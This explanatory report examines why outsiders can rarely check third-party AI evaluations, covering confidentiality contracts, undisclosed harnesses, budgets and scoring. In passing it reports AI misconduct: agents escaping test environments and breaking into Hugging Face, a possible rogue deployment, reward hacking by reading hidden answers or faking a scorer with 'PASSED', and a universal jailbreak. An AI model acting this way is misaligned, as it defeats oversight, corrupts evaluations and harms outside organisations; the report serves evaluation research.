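# Replicability of third-party AI evaluations: why outsiders often cannot check the results, and what would let them

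## What a third-party evaluation is and what it means to check one

A third-party evaluation is a test of an AI system, run by an organisation other than its developer, to establish or confirm a claim about the system, such as that a chatbot refuses to help with weapons or that a coding model cannot yet do the work of an AI researcher. An audit is broader, because the auditor judges whether a developer's claims or practices meet stated criteria, often using evaluations as part of the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of frontier systems as rigorous outside verification of safety and security claims, plus an assessment of systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. It counts a system as "frontier" if it is at most a year behind the best in existence. Everyday usage is looser. For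 example, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) groups evaluating, auditing and verifying as "third-party AI assessment".

Several kinds of organisation carry out third-party evaluations. METR, a research non-profit funded by donations, measures how much AI models can do without human help. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Governments have their own institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, the federal standards agency. CAISI has a classified evaluation process, and *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, an opinion article in Tech Policy Press, urges it to publish a second tier of evaluations. Commercial firms also have an interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors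 from UL Solutions, a product-testing company, and from the AI Underwriting Company.

Laws and company promises now depend on these organisations' findings. From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires signatories to give qualified outside evaluators adequate access, information and time. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the developer Anthropic, proposed using outside evaluators to confirm that an industry slowdown was real. Krywko reports that proposal in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* and points out that no standard yet exists for a rigorous audit.

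Some findings are also alarming enough that readers will want to know how firm they are. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes the organisation's access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concludes that AI agents inside such companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. Almost nobody outside METR and those four companies can examine the models behind that conclusion.

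Thorsten Holz, a computer-security researcher, argued in a 2026 *Science* editorial, *Who checks what AI can do?*, that the most important findings about frontier AI are also the hardest to verify, because results from pre-release evaluations and containment experiments stay largely inside the laboratories that produce them. Holz cited disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their research models had reached beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz thought the companies deserved credit for reporting this, but wrote that outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

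Outsiders did verify part of the account of one of these incidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. MINT Research recounts that three outside researchers afterwards spent six days on OpenAI's premises and reconstructed the agents' message board from roughly 1,300 transcripts. The scope agreed with OpenAI left out how the behaviour had arisen in training.

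### One evaluation, from the claim to the reader

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The evaluation is a good example because METR was candid about how it went.

METR wanted to know whether the model reached the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, and whether the model could fully automate AI research and development. The threshold is public, but OpenAI also privately gave METR updated answers to a questionnaire from METR's earlier risk report and information about incidents inside the company.

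The next detail is the model version, which a product name doesn't reliably identify. OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint (the saved state of the model at the end of training) and a "railfree" version, whose name suggests it lacks the usual guardrails. Only the developer can say exactly how two such versions differ, or which is closer to what customers use. Evaluators often get even earlier versions. For one Anthropic model, UK AISI tested an early snapshot and Apollo Research tested a pre-deployment snapshot, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Some evaluators want to test earlier still, during training. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that external deployment is no longer the important barrier for harm.

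METR accessed GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, an interface for sending prompts to OpenAI's computers and receiving the outputs. METR also saw the raw chain of thought, the model's intermediate reasoning in text. OpenAI kept the weights, the numbers that make up the model itself. API access also means the developer could read the evaluator's test questions, because they arrive on its machines in readable form. To address this, Anthropic offers an API setting under which it retains none of the content, as the Future of Life Institute notes.

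METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved within METR know about a non-public model, and they discuss it by codename.

The tasks came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, which has 228 of them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has a figure for how long a human expert needs for each task. For the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR timed people on five and estimated the rest, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR holds the information about the tasks and has a reason to keep it from the developer, but not all the tasks are equally secret. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes four levels of privacy in HCAST, the collection that supplies much of the suite, from tasks that only METR has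 seen to tasks whose solutions are online.

To attempt a task, a model needs a harness, the software around it that supplies prompts, tools, memory, retries and control logic. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff usually try the new model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a harness, and adjust it until spurious failures stop. This effort to draw out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and it can change the score. OpenAI contributed a setup guide for its own harness, Codex, but METR holds the record of what it tried, kept and rejected.

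The evaluator then runs each task six times independently, for about a thousand runs altogether. In theory the runs take a day, but in practice the whole process takes at least one to two weeks, partly because the infrastructure breaks or the tasks need fixing. The evaluator has a step record for each run, which is the full log of prompts, outputs, tool calls, tool results and scoring decisions.

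Scoring was the hardest part of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on its ReAct harness, a standard loop of reasoning and tool use. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR looks for such reward hacking with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several human reviewers then decide what to do with the flagged runs. Their decision greatly affects METR's headline measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task (in human expert time) at which a fitted curve gives the model an even chance of success. If cheating counts as failure, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). If the cheating runs are excluded, it is 71 hours (13 to 11,400). If cheating counts as success, it exceeds 270 hours, far outside the range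 in which METR trusts its tasks.

METR then wrote its report under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. It also says that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the exercise as formal oversight.

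The reader receives three very different numbers and METR's warning that none is a robust measurement. METR still concluded that the model fell short of the Critical threshold. It based that judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. A sceptical reader checking that conclusion would therefore have to start with figures from OpenAI, which developed the model being tested.

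### Five kinds of check, and three vocabularies for them

"Has anyone replicated this?" is ambiguous because established vocabularies define "replicated" differently. The first two columns below define the terms as used in the rest of this report.

| Term | What happens | Metrology | ACM, since 2020 | National Academies, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | The same evaluator runs the same test again under the same conditions | repeatability | repeatability | no separate term |
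| Reproduce | A different evaluator runs the same test with the same materials | reproducibility | reproduced | depends on what counts as data |
| Replicate | A different evaluator tests the same claim with its own materials | reproducibility | replicated | replicability |
| Reanalysis | Someone recomputes or rescores a result from the original records, without running the model again | none | no separate term | reproducibility |
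| Re-performance | A second auditor redoes an audit, or part of it, with access equal to the first auditor's | none | none | none |

The International Vocabulary of Metrology is the standard glossary for the science of measurement. It uses "repeatability" for measurements made with the same procedure, operators, instrument and place, and "reproducibility" for those in which the places, operators and instruments differ. A "replicate" measurement is just another reading.

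The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main learned society in computing, awards badges to papers whose results other teams have obtained. Under ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a result is "reproduced" when a different team obtains it with the authors' own materials, and "replicated" when that team develops its materials independently. Until 2020 ACM used the two words the other way round, and it swapped them after discussions with a standards body. It did not change its older badges, so "reproduced" on a 2019 paper can mean what "replicated" means on a 2021 paper.

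The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same input data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as getting consistent results across studies that each gathered their own data. American Laboratory's *A Critical Review of Reproducibility and Replicability from the NAS in 2019* warns that these definitions differ from common usage.

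They are also awkward to apply to a language model. If a second evaluator reruns the model with the first one's tasks and harness, this is reproducibility if the tasks are the data, but replicability if the model's answers are the data, because the rerun produces new answers. The Academies expected "near bitwise agreement" in many reproductions, which is too strict a standard for a system whose answers can vary from run to run. Their advice that researchers share the output of any nondeterministic step is more useful. In an AI evaluation, that output is the step records, and a person who works from them is doing a reanalysis.

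### What a doubter would need: 83 of 100

In an invented case, an evaluator reports that a model solved 83 of 100 software-repair tasks, with one attempt at each, and cites the score as evidence that the model can handle routine maintenance unsupervised. A reader doubts the result, but the evaluator has published only the total.

The reader could ask the evaluator to repeat the test. The evaluator would have to be willing and still have access to the same model version, but it would not have to disclose anything. A repeat shows how much the score varies by chance. Suppose the model always solves 75 of the tasks, always fails nine, and has an even chance on the other 16. The expected score is 75 + 8 = 83, and the standard deviation from run to run is √(16 × ¼) = 2, so a second run would nearly always score between 79 and 87. (This pattern is realistic. METR found that on tasks that take a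 human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest.) A second score of 60 would mean that something had changed or broken. But if the scoring script wrongly passes ten faulty repairs, it will probably pass them again, and the two scores will be similar even though both are too high.

The doubter needs records for a reanalysis, and the possible checks depend on which records are available. With a list of passes and failures by task, the doubter can recount the total, recompute the uncertainty and see whether the failures cluster among the harder repairs. With the step records and the scoring rules, the doubter can also question individual verdicts. If 12 of the 83 successes came from reading a hidden answer file, the score under a strict rule is 71. The three estimates for GPT-5.6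 Sol likewise came from different treatments of the same runs. The doubter cannot learn from the records how the model would have done with better prompts, and cannot easily tell whether the evaluator left some runs out.

To reproduce the result, a second evaluator needs the 100 tasks, the harness with its settings and limits, the scoring code, and the same version of the model. If the two scores differ by more than chance would produce, that suggests an undocumented step, a mistake in the report, or a model that changed while keeping the same name. Reproduction can become impossible if the model is withdrawn. When METR moved to its present suite, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 earlier models, in part because some were no longer publicly available. A second evaluator who uses the same materials also inherits any faults in them. In the same revision, METR removed 15 of its 170 old tasks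 and updated 53, generally because a description was confusing, the task was easy to reward-hack, or the scoring function had errors.

The developer may be the party best placed to reproduce an outside finding. The Future of Life Institute reports that in the Anthropic case above, the outside organisations sent summaries of their initial findings to Anthropic, which was to reproduce them and compare them with its internal investigations. This check could catch an evaluator's mistake, but it does less to reassure a reader who distrusts the developer.

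To replicate a result, a second evaluator needs access to the model and, from the first evaluator, only a clear statement of the claim. It writes its own repair tasks and builds its own harness. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so access to one requires no permission. Of the 15 model evaluation reports in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, three had no company involvement, and all three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights are public.

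If the replication also yields a high score, the claim is well supported, since two separately built tests are unlikely to share the same defects. If it yields 64 of 100, the meaning is unclear, because the second set of tasks may be harder or its harness weaker. The National Academies note that in science generally, a failure to replicate does not by itself mean that anything was wrong with the original, and that finding out takes further work. A replication therefore tests the claim about maintenance but is a poor way to check the original score of 83.

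Re-performance applies when the score is one piece of evidence in an audit. Suppose an auditor read the evaluation, interviewed staff, reviewed incident logs and concluded that the developer had met its own safety policy. To repeat that work, a second auditor needs access to the same model, documents and staff, which the developer must agree to provide or be compelled by law to provide. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually grant non-public access through bespoke contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, so a second auditor may not know what equal access would be. Re-performance can expose evidence that the first auditor overlooked, or a conclusion that a competent colleague would not have drawn. It will not reveal a log that the developer withheld from both auditors, and the public still sees only the auditors' conclusions.

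### Checkability, validity and independence

A test's validity, meaning whether it measures the right thing, is separate from whether others can examine its results. In the invented case, ten evaluators could run the 100 tasks and all get 83, and the model might still be hopeless at maintenance, because real repairs come with vague bug reports and colleagues who must agree to the change. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* warns that benchmark performance does not always equal reliable performance in the real world. METR says the tasks in its own suite are "cleaner" than most paid work. In its follow-up research, agents did substantially worse when METR judged their output as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

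Models may also behave differently when a tester is asking. Krywko reports that Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, kept the tasks fixed and varied the identity it presented to the model. The effects were small on average, but answers to apparent employees of AI companies tended to be more cautious. An effect like that could recur in every rerun, so reproducing the score would not remove the problem.

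An evaluator's independence depends on who pays it, who can silence it, and whom its staff would be reluctant to offend. Some critics of proposals to embed evaluators inside AI companies worry that the staff would be reluctant to offend their hosts. Even an independent evaluator can produce a result that nobody can check. In August 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on prompts that Google could not see. According to MINT Research, AVERI took no compensation, and it alone decrypted and graded the answers. AVERI gave Google its findings in a confidential report, and the partners published the method without a score, so outsiders can study how the test worked but have no result to reproduce.

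An evaluation can also be checkable without being independent. If a developer tests its own model on public tasks and releases the harness, settings and logs, an outsider with access to the model can find errors in the test. Readers then have less reason to worry about the developer's motives. When they can get none of the tasks, the logs or the model version, they have to rely mostly on the evaluator's reputation.

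## Undisclosed procedures and why a score depends on them

Evaluators usually publish something about their methods, but often too little for anyone else to run the same test. The argument that this matters has three steps:

1. A score depends on procedural choices, such as how long the model may work and how many attempts it gets.
2. Reports often omit those choices.
3. So when a second evaluator gets a different score, nobody can tell whether someone made a mistake or the two procedures simply differed.

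There is strong evidence that reports omit procedures. How much a score depends on those procedures varies greatly from test to test, which affects how often the conclusion holds.

### Does the harness matter more than the model?

Many researchers call the harness a "scaffold", and they have reached very different results about how much it matters.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks. They ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software. The most basic harness had no retries and could not condense a long history. The fullest checked the model's work at every step and could return to an earlier state. GLM-5.1 solved 52.5% of the tasks in the basic harness and 65.5%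 in the full one, and the other two models each gained 8.5 points. Changing the model within a harness moved the score by only 2.5 to 5 points.

These numbers partly reflect the study's design. Zhang and colleagues chose models with similar leaderboard scores and made one harness deliberately bare, which limited the differences between models and left room for large differences between harnesses. They also reported that changing the harness reversed the order of two models in six of nine cases, but three of those six reversals depend on a lead of half a point, or one success in 200 attempts.

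*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller effect when comparing three existing harnesses on 642 programming tasks. The best and worst harnesses were 0.9 points apart for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for a weaker model, Inkling. The harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. However, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks in every harness, so a better harness could hardly have helped them.

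Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised their coding products, Claude Code and Codex, for their own models, so METR might have been underestimating those models by using its own, more general harnesses. According to METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), it probably wasn't. When METR resampled its results, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's harness in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

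The research group Epoch AI reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that switching the harness changes scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI also runs this benchmark itself. When it upgraded its harness in February 2026, the models it retested did significantly better, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from the choice of benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how consistently different harnesses rank the same models. The consistency is 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, although the second estimate is very uncertain (0.004 to 0.577). On safety benchmarks, the harness may not matter much. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a large study of six models by Gringras, who found only small effects when the evaluation format stayed the same.

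Small samples can also mislead. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o's average score on 15 customer-service tasks shifted by 0.267, equivalent to four tasks, when only the harness changed. Chance alone could account for about two of those tasks.

### Budgets, attempts, prompts, versions and scorers

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and an evaluator has to decide how many a model may use. In a UK AISI study on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to break into, raising this limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports this figure but doesn't specify the model or whether the gain is relative or in percentage points.

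UK AISI researchers have since reused data from one of the institute's ranges, a 32-step attack called The Last Ones. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found that three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest had stopped improving, and the newest had levelled off after completing most of the steps. For the three in between, a score at that budget is lower than the best the model could do with more tokens.

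McFadyen and colleagues also ran six models on five other tests, with far more generous budgets than usual for some of them:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
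| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. Still, a score on either test is hard to interpret without knowing the budget, while on HealthBench leaving out the budget would hardly matter. The budget also made little difference in one of METR's checks, where giving Claude Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

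How the harness manages a long task can matter as much as the token limit. When the history becomes too long for the model to take in at once, some harnesses replace the earlier part with a summary, which is called compaction. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges with compaction than without it, but the text of the playbook doesn't give the size of the difference. In the original results, published in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 (its technical report on the model), GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15 scenarios, but the card's description of the ranges mentions neither compaction nor a token limit.

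The same card shows how much the number of attempts matters. On UK AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% with one attempt per task and 90.5% when it had five attempts and needed only one success. On its own ranges, OpenAI gives the model 16 attempts and counts a single success as a pass. GPT-5.5 completed one of UK AISI's ranges in one of ten attempts. If its true chance of success were 10% per attempt, it would pass a range under OpenAI's rule 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶), so one evaluator could report "10%" and another "pass" for the same ability.

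Even "one attempt" is ambiguous, because some evaluators let a model submit several answers in a single attempt. McFadyen and colleagues found that resubmitting answers on Humanity's Last Exam raised the score by 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it wasn't.

The wording of the prompt seems to matter less, at least for recent models on simple tests. Epoch AI found a different prompt in each of four software libraries that run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions. The libraries' default temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature, one open-weight model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but Epoch AI saw as much variation when it changed nothing.

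The API or service used to reach the model can matter more. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported that scores on a customer-service test differed by 23 points between its own API and a standard one. Epoch AI found that an open-weight model performed equally well at all three levels of reasoning effort on Amazon's service, because the setting never reached the model. The version of the model matters too. Anthropic gave UK AISI two successive checkpoints of Mythos Preview, and the newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges.

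Finally, the scorer can be wrong. Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The old scoring program had marked 44 runs by two leading models as failures because it couldn't install its tests over files the models had edited, and no run failed for that reason after the repair. Internet access also affected the results. One leading model had copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it solved only 237 of those tasks after the benchmark's maintainers blocked access to GitHub, which hosts the solutions.

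### What published reports leave out

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) examined 101,955 published results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The results came from Every Eval Ever, a shared repository that gathers them from leaderboards, evaluation software and volunteers. The researchers added benchmark descriptions that a language model had compiled from papers and catalogues, and model details from two public databases. They also had to match model names, because sources may call the same model "gpt-4" or "OpenAI GPT-4".

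They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff to decide what a report should contain. For a test to be rerun, they say, the report should include at least the temperature and the maximum number of tokens. For agents, it should also include the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

They then grouped the results by model, benchmark and metric. Of the 50,461 groups, 96.5% lacked at least one of the minimum details. The maximum number of tokens was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For agents, where the procedure can matter most, the plan and the limits were always missing.

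Developers disclosed less than third parties. In 180 cases where both had reported on the same model and benchmark, developers supplied on average 0.0% of the basic details, and third parties only 16.6%. Some of the third parties' lead may come from evaluation software that records settings automatically.

The 96.5% figure probably overstates the problem a little. A setting that appears only in a paper's appendix may be missing from the repository, and the temperature might not have changed the score much. But the minimum leaves out the random seed and the hardware, so a result that meets it may still be hard to reproduce.

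Usually there is no second score to compare. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of groups (94 of 181), but only 7.2% of all combinations with more than one reporting party had a gap that large. Some of the gaps may also be due to chance, because Reuel and colleagues applied the 5% threshold to every benchmark and ignored sampling variance. Epoch AI's scores on GPQA-Diamond varied by about six points between runs with an unchanged setup.

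Developers also publish comparisons between models tested under different procedures. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) analysed a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models. Only eight of the developers had rerun the rival models under one setup, while 22 had copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports. Developers sometimes have to copy scores because they can't run a rival's model. But unless the report marks the copied scores, readers can't tell whether a five-point lead comes from the model or the procedure. Eight of the 40 reports included any third-party evaluation.

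Language models did the coding for Türkoğlu's study, and no human had checked it, although a program confirmed that the supporting quotations were genuine. The sample also excludes models without a linked paper, and those models are probably the worst documented.

Sometimes even the metric behind a score is undisclosed. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and designed a one-page summary that a developer could publish with a model. When they filled one in for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model, they had no metric to enter for six of the 11 capability benchmarks.

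These studies mostly cover ordinary benchmarks, but third-party tests of dangerous capabilities can have similar gaps. The GPT-5.5 system card gives UK AISI's token limits and the number of attempts on its range. It also summarises tests by Irregular, a security company, and reports that the model solved seven of 11 long cyber challenges with an average success rate of 26%. That summary doesn't include the harness, the token limit or the number of attempts.

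### A second evaluator gets 71

Suppose a second evaluator runs the 100 software-repair tasks from the invented case and gets 71 instead of 83. Both reports give only the total and say that the model had one attempt at each task. A reader who wants to know why the scores differ has many possibilities to consider:

| Possible explanation | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|
| Chance | Repeated runs, or the outcome of each task |
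| The second harness was weaker | Both harnesses, with their prompts, tools and retry rules |
| The second model ran out of tokens or time | Both limits, and the number of runs that reached them |
| The first model could resubmit failed repairs within its one attempt | The rules on submissions and feedback |
| The evaluators tested different versions of the model, or one provider served it badly | The checkpoint, the settings and the means of access |
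| The first scorer passed faulty repairs, or the second failed sound ones | The scoring code and its verdicts |
| The first model found 12 answers online or in a hidden file | The rules on internet access and the treatment of cheating |
| One evaluator miscounted or left out some runs | The original records |

The reader can't even rule out chance, because the published totals don't show how many tasks could go either way. If only 16 could, as supposed earlier, chance could hardly produce a gap of 12. But the totals also allow the standard deviation of the gap to be as high as √(100 × 0.83 × 0.17 + 100 × 0.71 × 0.29) ≈ 5.9. A gap of 12 would then be about two standard deviations, which is unlikely but possible.

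The second evaluator can still vary its own procedure to help tell an error from a difference in procedure. If its score stays near 71 with twice the budget and in three different harnesses, the budget and the harness become less likely explanations and an error more likely. If the score rises to 83 with the larger budget, the budget is a good candidate, although the first evaluator might have used a small budget and a lenient scorer. Such experiments cost money, especially when a single attempt uses 100 million tokens. The second evaluator could also ask the first what procedure it used. The answer may satisfy both evaluators, but readers will have to take their word for it.

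### Reasons for evaluators to keep their freedom, and some secrets

Requiring every evaluator to use the same procedure would make scores easier to compare, but would make some evaluations worse. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts used Codex to build a custom harness that kept a successful attack going from one request to the next. They found a universal jailbreak, which a standard set of prompts might have missed. This single pattern got past the safeguards on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied.

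OpenAI therefore recommends a different approach for each kind of claim. To find the most a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest credible harness. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use a shared harness or a standard set of them. To test safeguards, they should work as the attacker in question would. This is sensible, although OpenAI has an interest in which harness evaluators share. It suggests its own Codex as a possible shared harness for comparing different companies' models, and METR notes that OpenAI optimised Codex for OpenAI models.

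Evaluators can choose their own methods and still disclose them. Zhang and colleagues want evaluators to describe their harnesses, but don't want to require identical ones. However, writing a description takes work, particularly when an expert has improvised for days, and a full account of a jailbreak would help attackers.

A published procedure can also help developers raise their scores without improving their models. The old scoring program for SWE-Bench Pro ran in the same environment as the agent. Dan and colleagues showed that an agent could get full marks without repairing anything by replacing the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED". Anyone who had read the scoring code could have worked this out. Dan and colleagues published the trick and a fix because others who run benchmarks need to defend against it.

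A developer can use the scoring code to game a test, but gains little from knowing that each attempt was limited to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who plans to reuse the test therefore has a reason to withhold the scoring code, but hardly any reason to withhold the token budget. Secrecy also makes it easier for an evaluator to game the result by trying several harnesses and reporting the one that gives the most convenient score. Zhang and colleagues concede that disclosure alone may not prevent this.

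### OpenAI's list

In May 2026 OpenAI proposed that standards for third-party evaluations should require reports to state:

- the claim that the evaluation tests
- the content of the tasks
- the tested system, including the model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards
- the budget, including turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost
- the methods of elicitation
- the checks for cheating, contamination, refusals and deliberate underperformance, and their effect on the score.

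If both evaluators of the software-repair tasks had followed this list, the reader could compare their budgets, harnesses and retries, and would know whether the first evaluator found cheating in any runs and how it scored them. That information would confirm or rule out several of the explanations for the 12-point gap.

The list omits the exact prompts, the scoring code, how the model was accessed and a measure of chance variation. OpenAI wants reports to be detailed enough for decision makers to understand them, but a second evaluator needs more detail to rerun the test. The "harness card" that Zhang and colleagues propose comes closer to providing it. Its seven headings cover things such as tool definitions, error handling, retry rules and how the harness shortens the history.

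OpenAI also does not specify how third parties should evaluate a model's tendency to misbehave, as opposed to its abilities. Much of Apollo Research's work is evaluating that tendency.

The biggest gap in the list is that OpenAI asks evaluators to supply all these details "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". OpenAI doesn't say who decides whether a concern is justified, or require evaluators to disclose in the report that they left something out. An evaluator could omit the harness and the token budget at a developer's request and still follow the list.

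## Confidential evaluation reports

Before testing starts, the developer and the evaluator usually agree in a contract which details are too sensitive to publish. The developer has strong bargaining power because it can refuse access to the model.

The evaluator signs a non-disclosure agreement, tests the model and sends its findings to the developer. The developer then reviews anything the evaluator wants to publish, and may include its own summary in a system card. One evaluation can therefore produce a full private report, a shorter public report and a few paragraphs in the system card, and outsiders may see only those paragraphs.

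Evaluation reports are kept confidential partly because many evaluations are meant to help the developer. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the industry body's members, outside assessments can complement both stages of a company's internal risk assessment. An evaluation report written for that purpose only has to reach the company.

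### What evaluators sign

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes three excerpts from the company's agreements with outside testers. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so individual contracts may differ.

One excerpt lets evaluators use their results for research and academic publication if the use is non-commercial, they disclose no confidential information without OpenAI's advance permission, and OpenAI approves the publication in writing. Confidential information includes the outputs of non-public models and anything evaluators create or discover by using them. Under another excerpt, the terms of the agreement are also confidential.

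If the first evaluator in the software-repair case had signed these terms and tested an unreleased model, its step records, its list of passes and failures, and even the total of 83 would be confidential. The evaluator would need OpenAI's permission to share the records with a skeptic who wanted to reanalyze them. If it refused the request, it might not be free to explain why, because the contract is confidential too.

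Releasing the model wouldn't necessarily end the confidentiality. The definition of a non-public model covers unreleased "versions and snapshots", so if the evaluator tested an early checkpoint and OpenAI released a later one, the records would apparently stay confidential.

The third excerpt lifts the restrictions after two years, except for trade secrets. It uses different names for the parties, so it may come from another kind of contract. Two years is a long time to wait to check the results, since the developer may have withdrawn the model by then.

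OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that it tries to make publication possible. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published reports after such a review. However, the published reports do not show how much OpenAI changed them or how many others it blocked.

A review by the developer can catch mistakes, such as a wrong setting that only the developer would notice. The developer needs only a right to comment to point these out, and a right of approval would also let it block a correct report.

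OpenAI has sometimes made its assessors' criticisms public. For the launch of its open-weight gpt-oss models, it asked outsiders to review its experiments on how far a malicious user could retrain the models to cause harm. It didn't ask them to repeat the experiments, because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the necessary infrastructure and expertise. OpenAI then said publicly which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest.

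### Missing information about the terms

Readers could take restrictive terms into account if reports described them, but few reports do. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems, published between 2023 and early 2025 by developers and outside evaluators. They gave each report 0, 1 or 2 points for how thoroughly it covered each of nine topics. They scored disclosure, not quality, so a report could get full marks for explaining why nobody had reviewed it.

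The reports scored highest for describing their limitations (1.30 on average) and what they had evaluated (1.25). They scored much lower on access and resources (0.35) and on the integrity of the process (0.15), which includes how the auditors were chosen and paid. Only seven reports specified the evaluators' access or resources, and none did so comprehensively. Three covered the selection of evaluators, conflicts of interest or contracts, but these tended to discuss the people hired for human baselines instead of the evaluators.

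Seven of the 20 reports came from outside evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, and the UK and US government institutes), and all seven scored zero on integrity. The sample is small and the reports are old, but they come from some of the best-known evaluators.

Contracts are probably not the only reason for these gaps. Staufer and colleagues also interviewed ten experts, and one mentioned a lack of time and a belief that the technical details were enough to show an evaluation's quality.

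Rules and standards did little to fill the gaps. Staufer and colleagues analysed 21 governance frameworks, of which eight called for disclosure about the integrity of the process and two for disclosure of the auditors' access and resources. OpenAI's more recent list covers resources, but the summary of it in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* covers only the test itself. A report could include every item without mentioning that the developer had approved the text.

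### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

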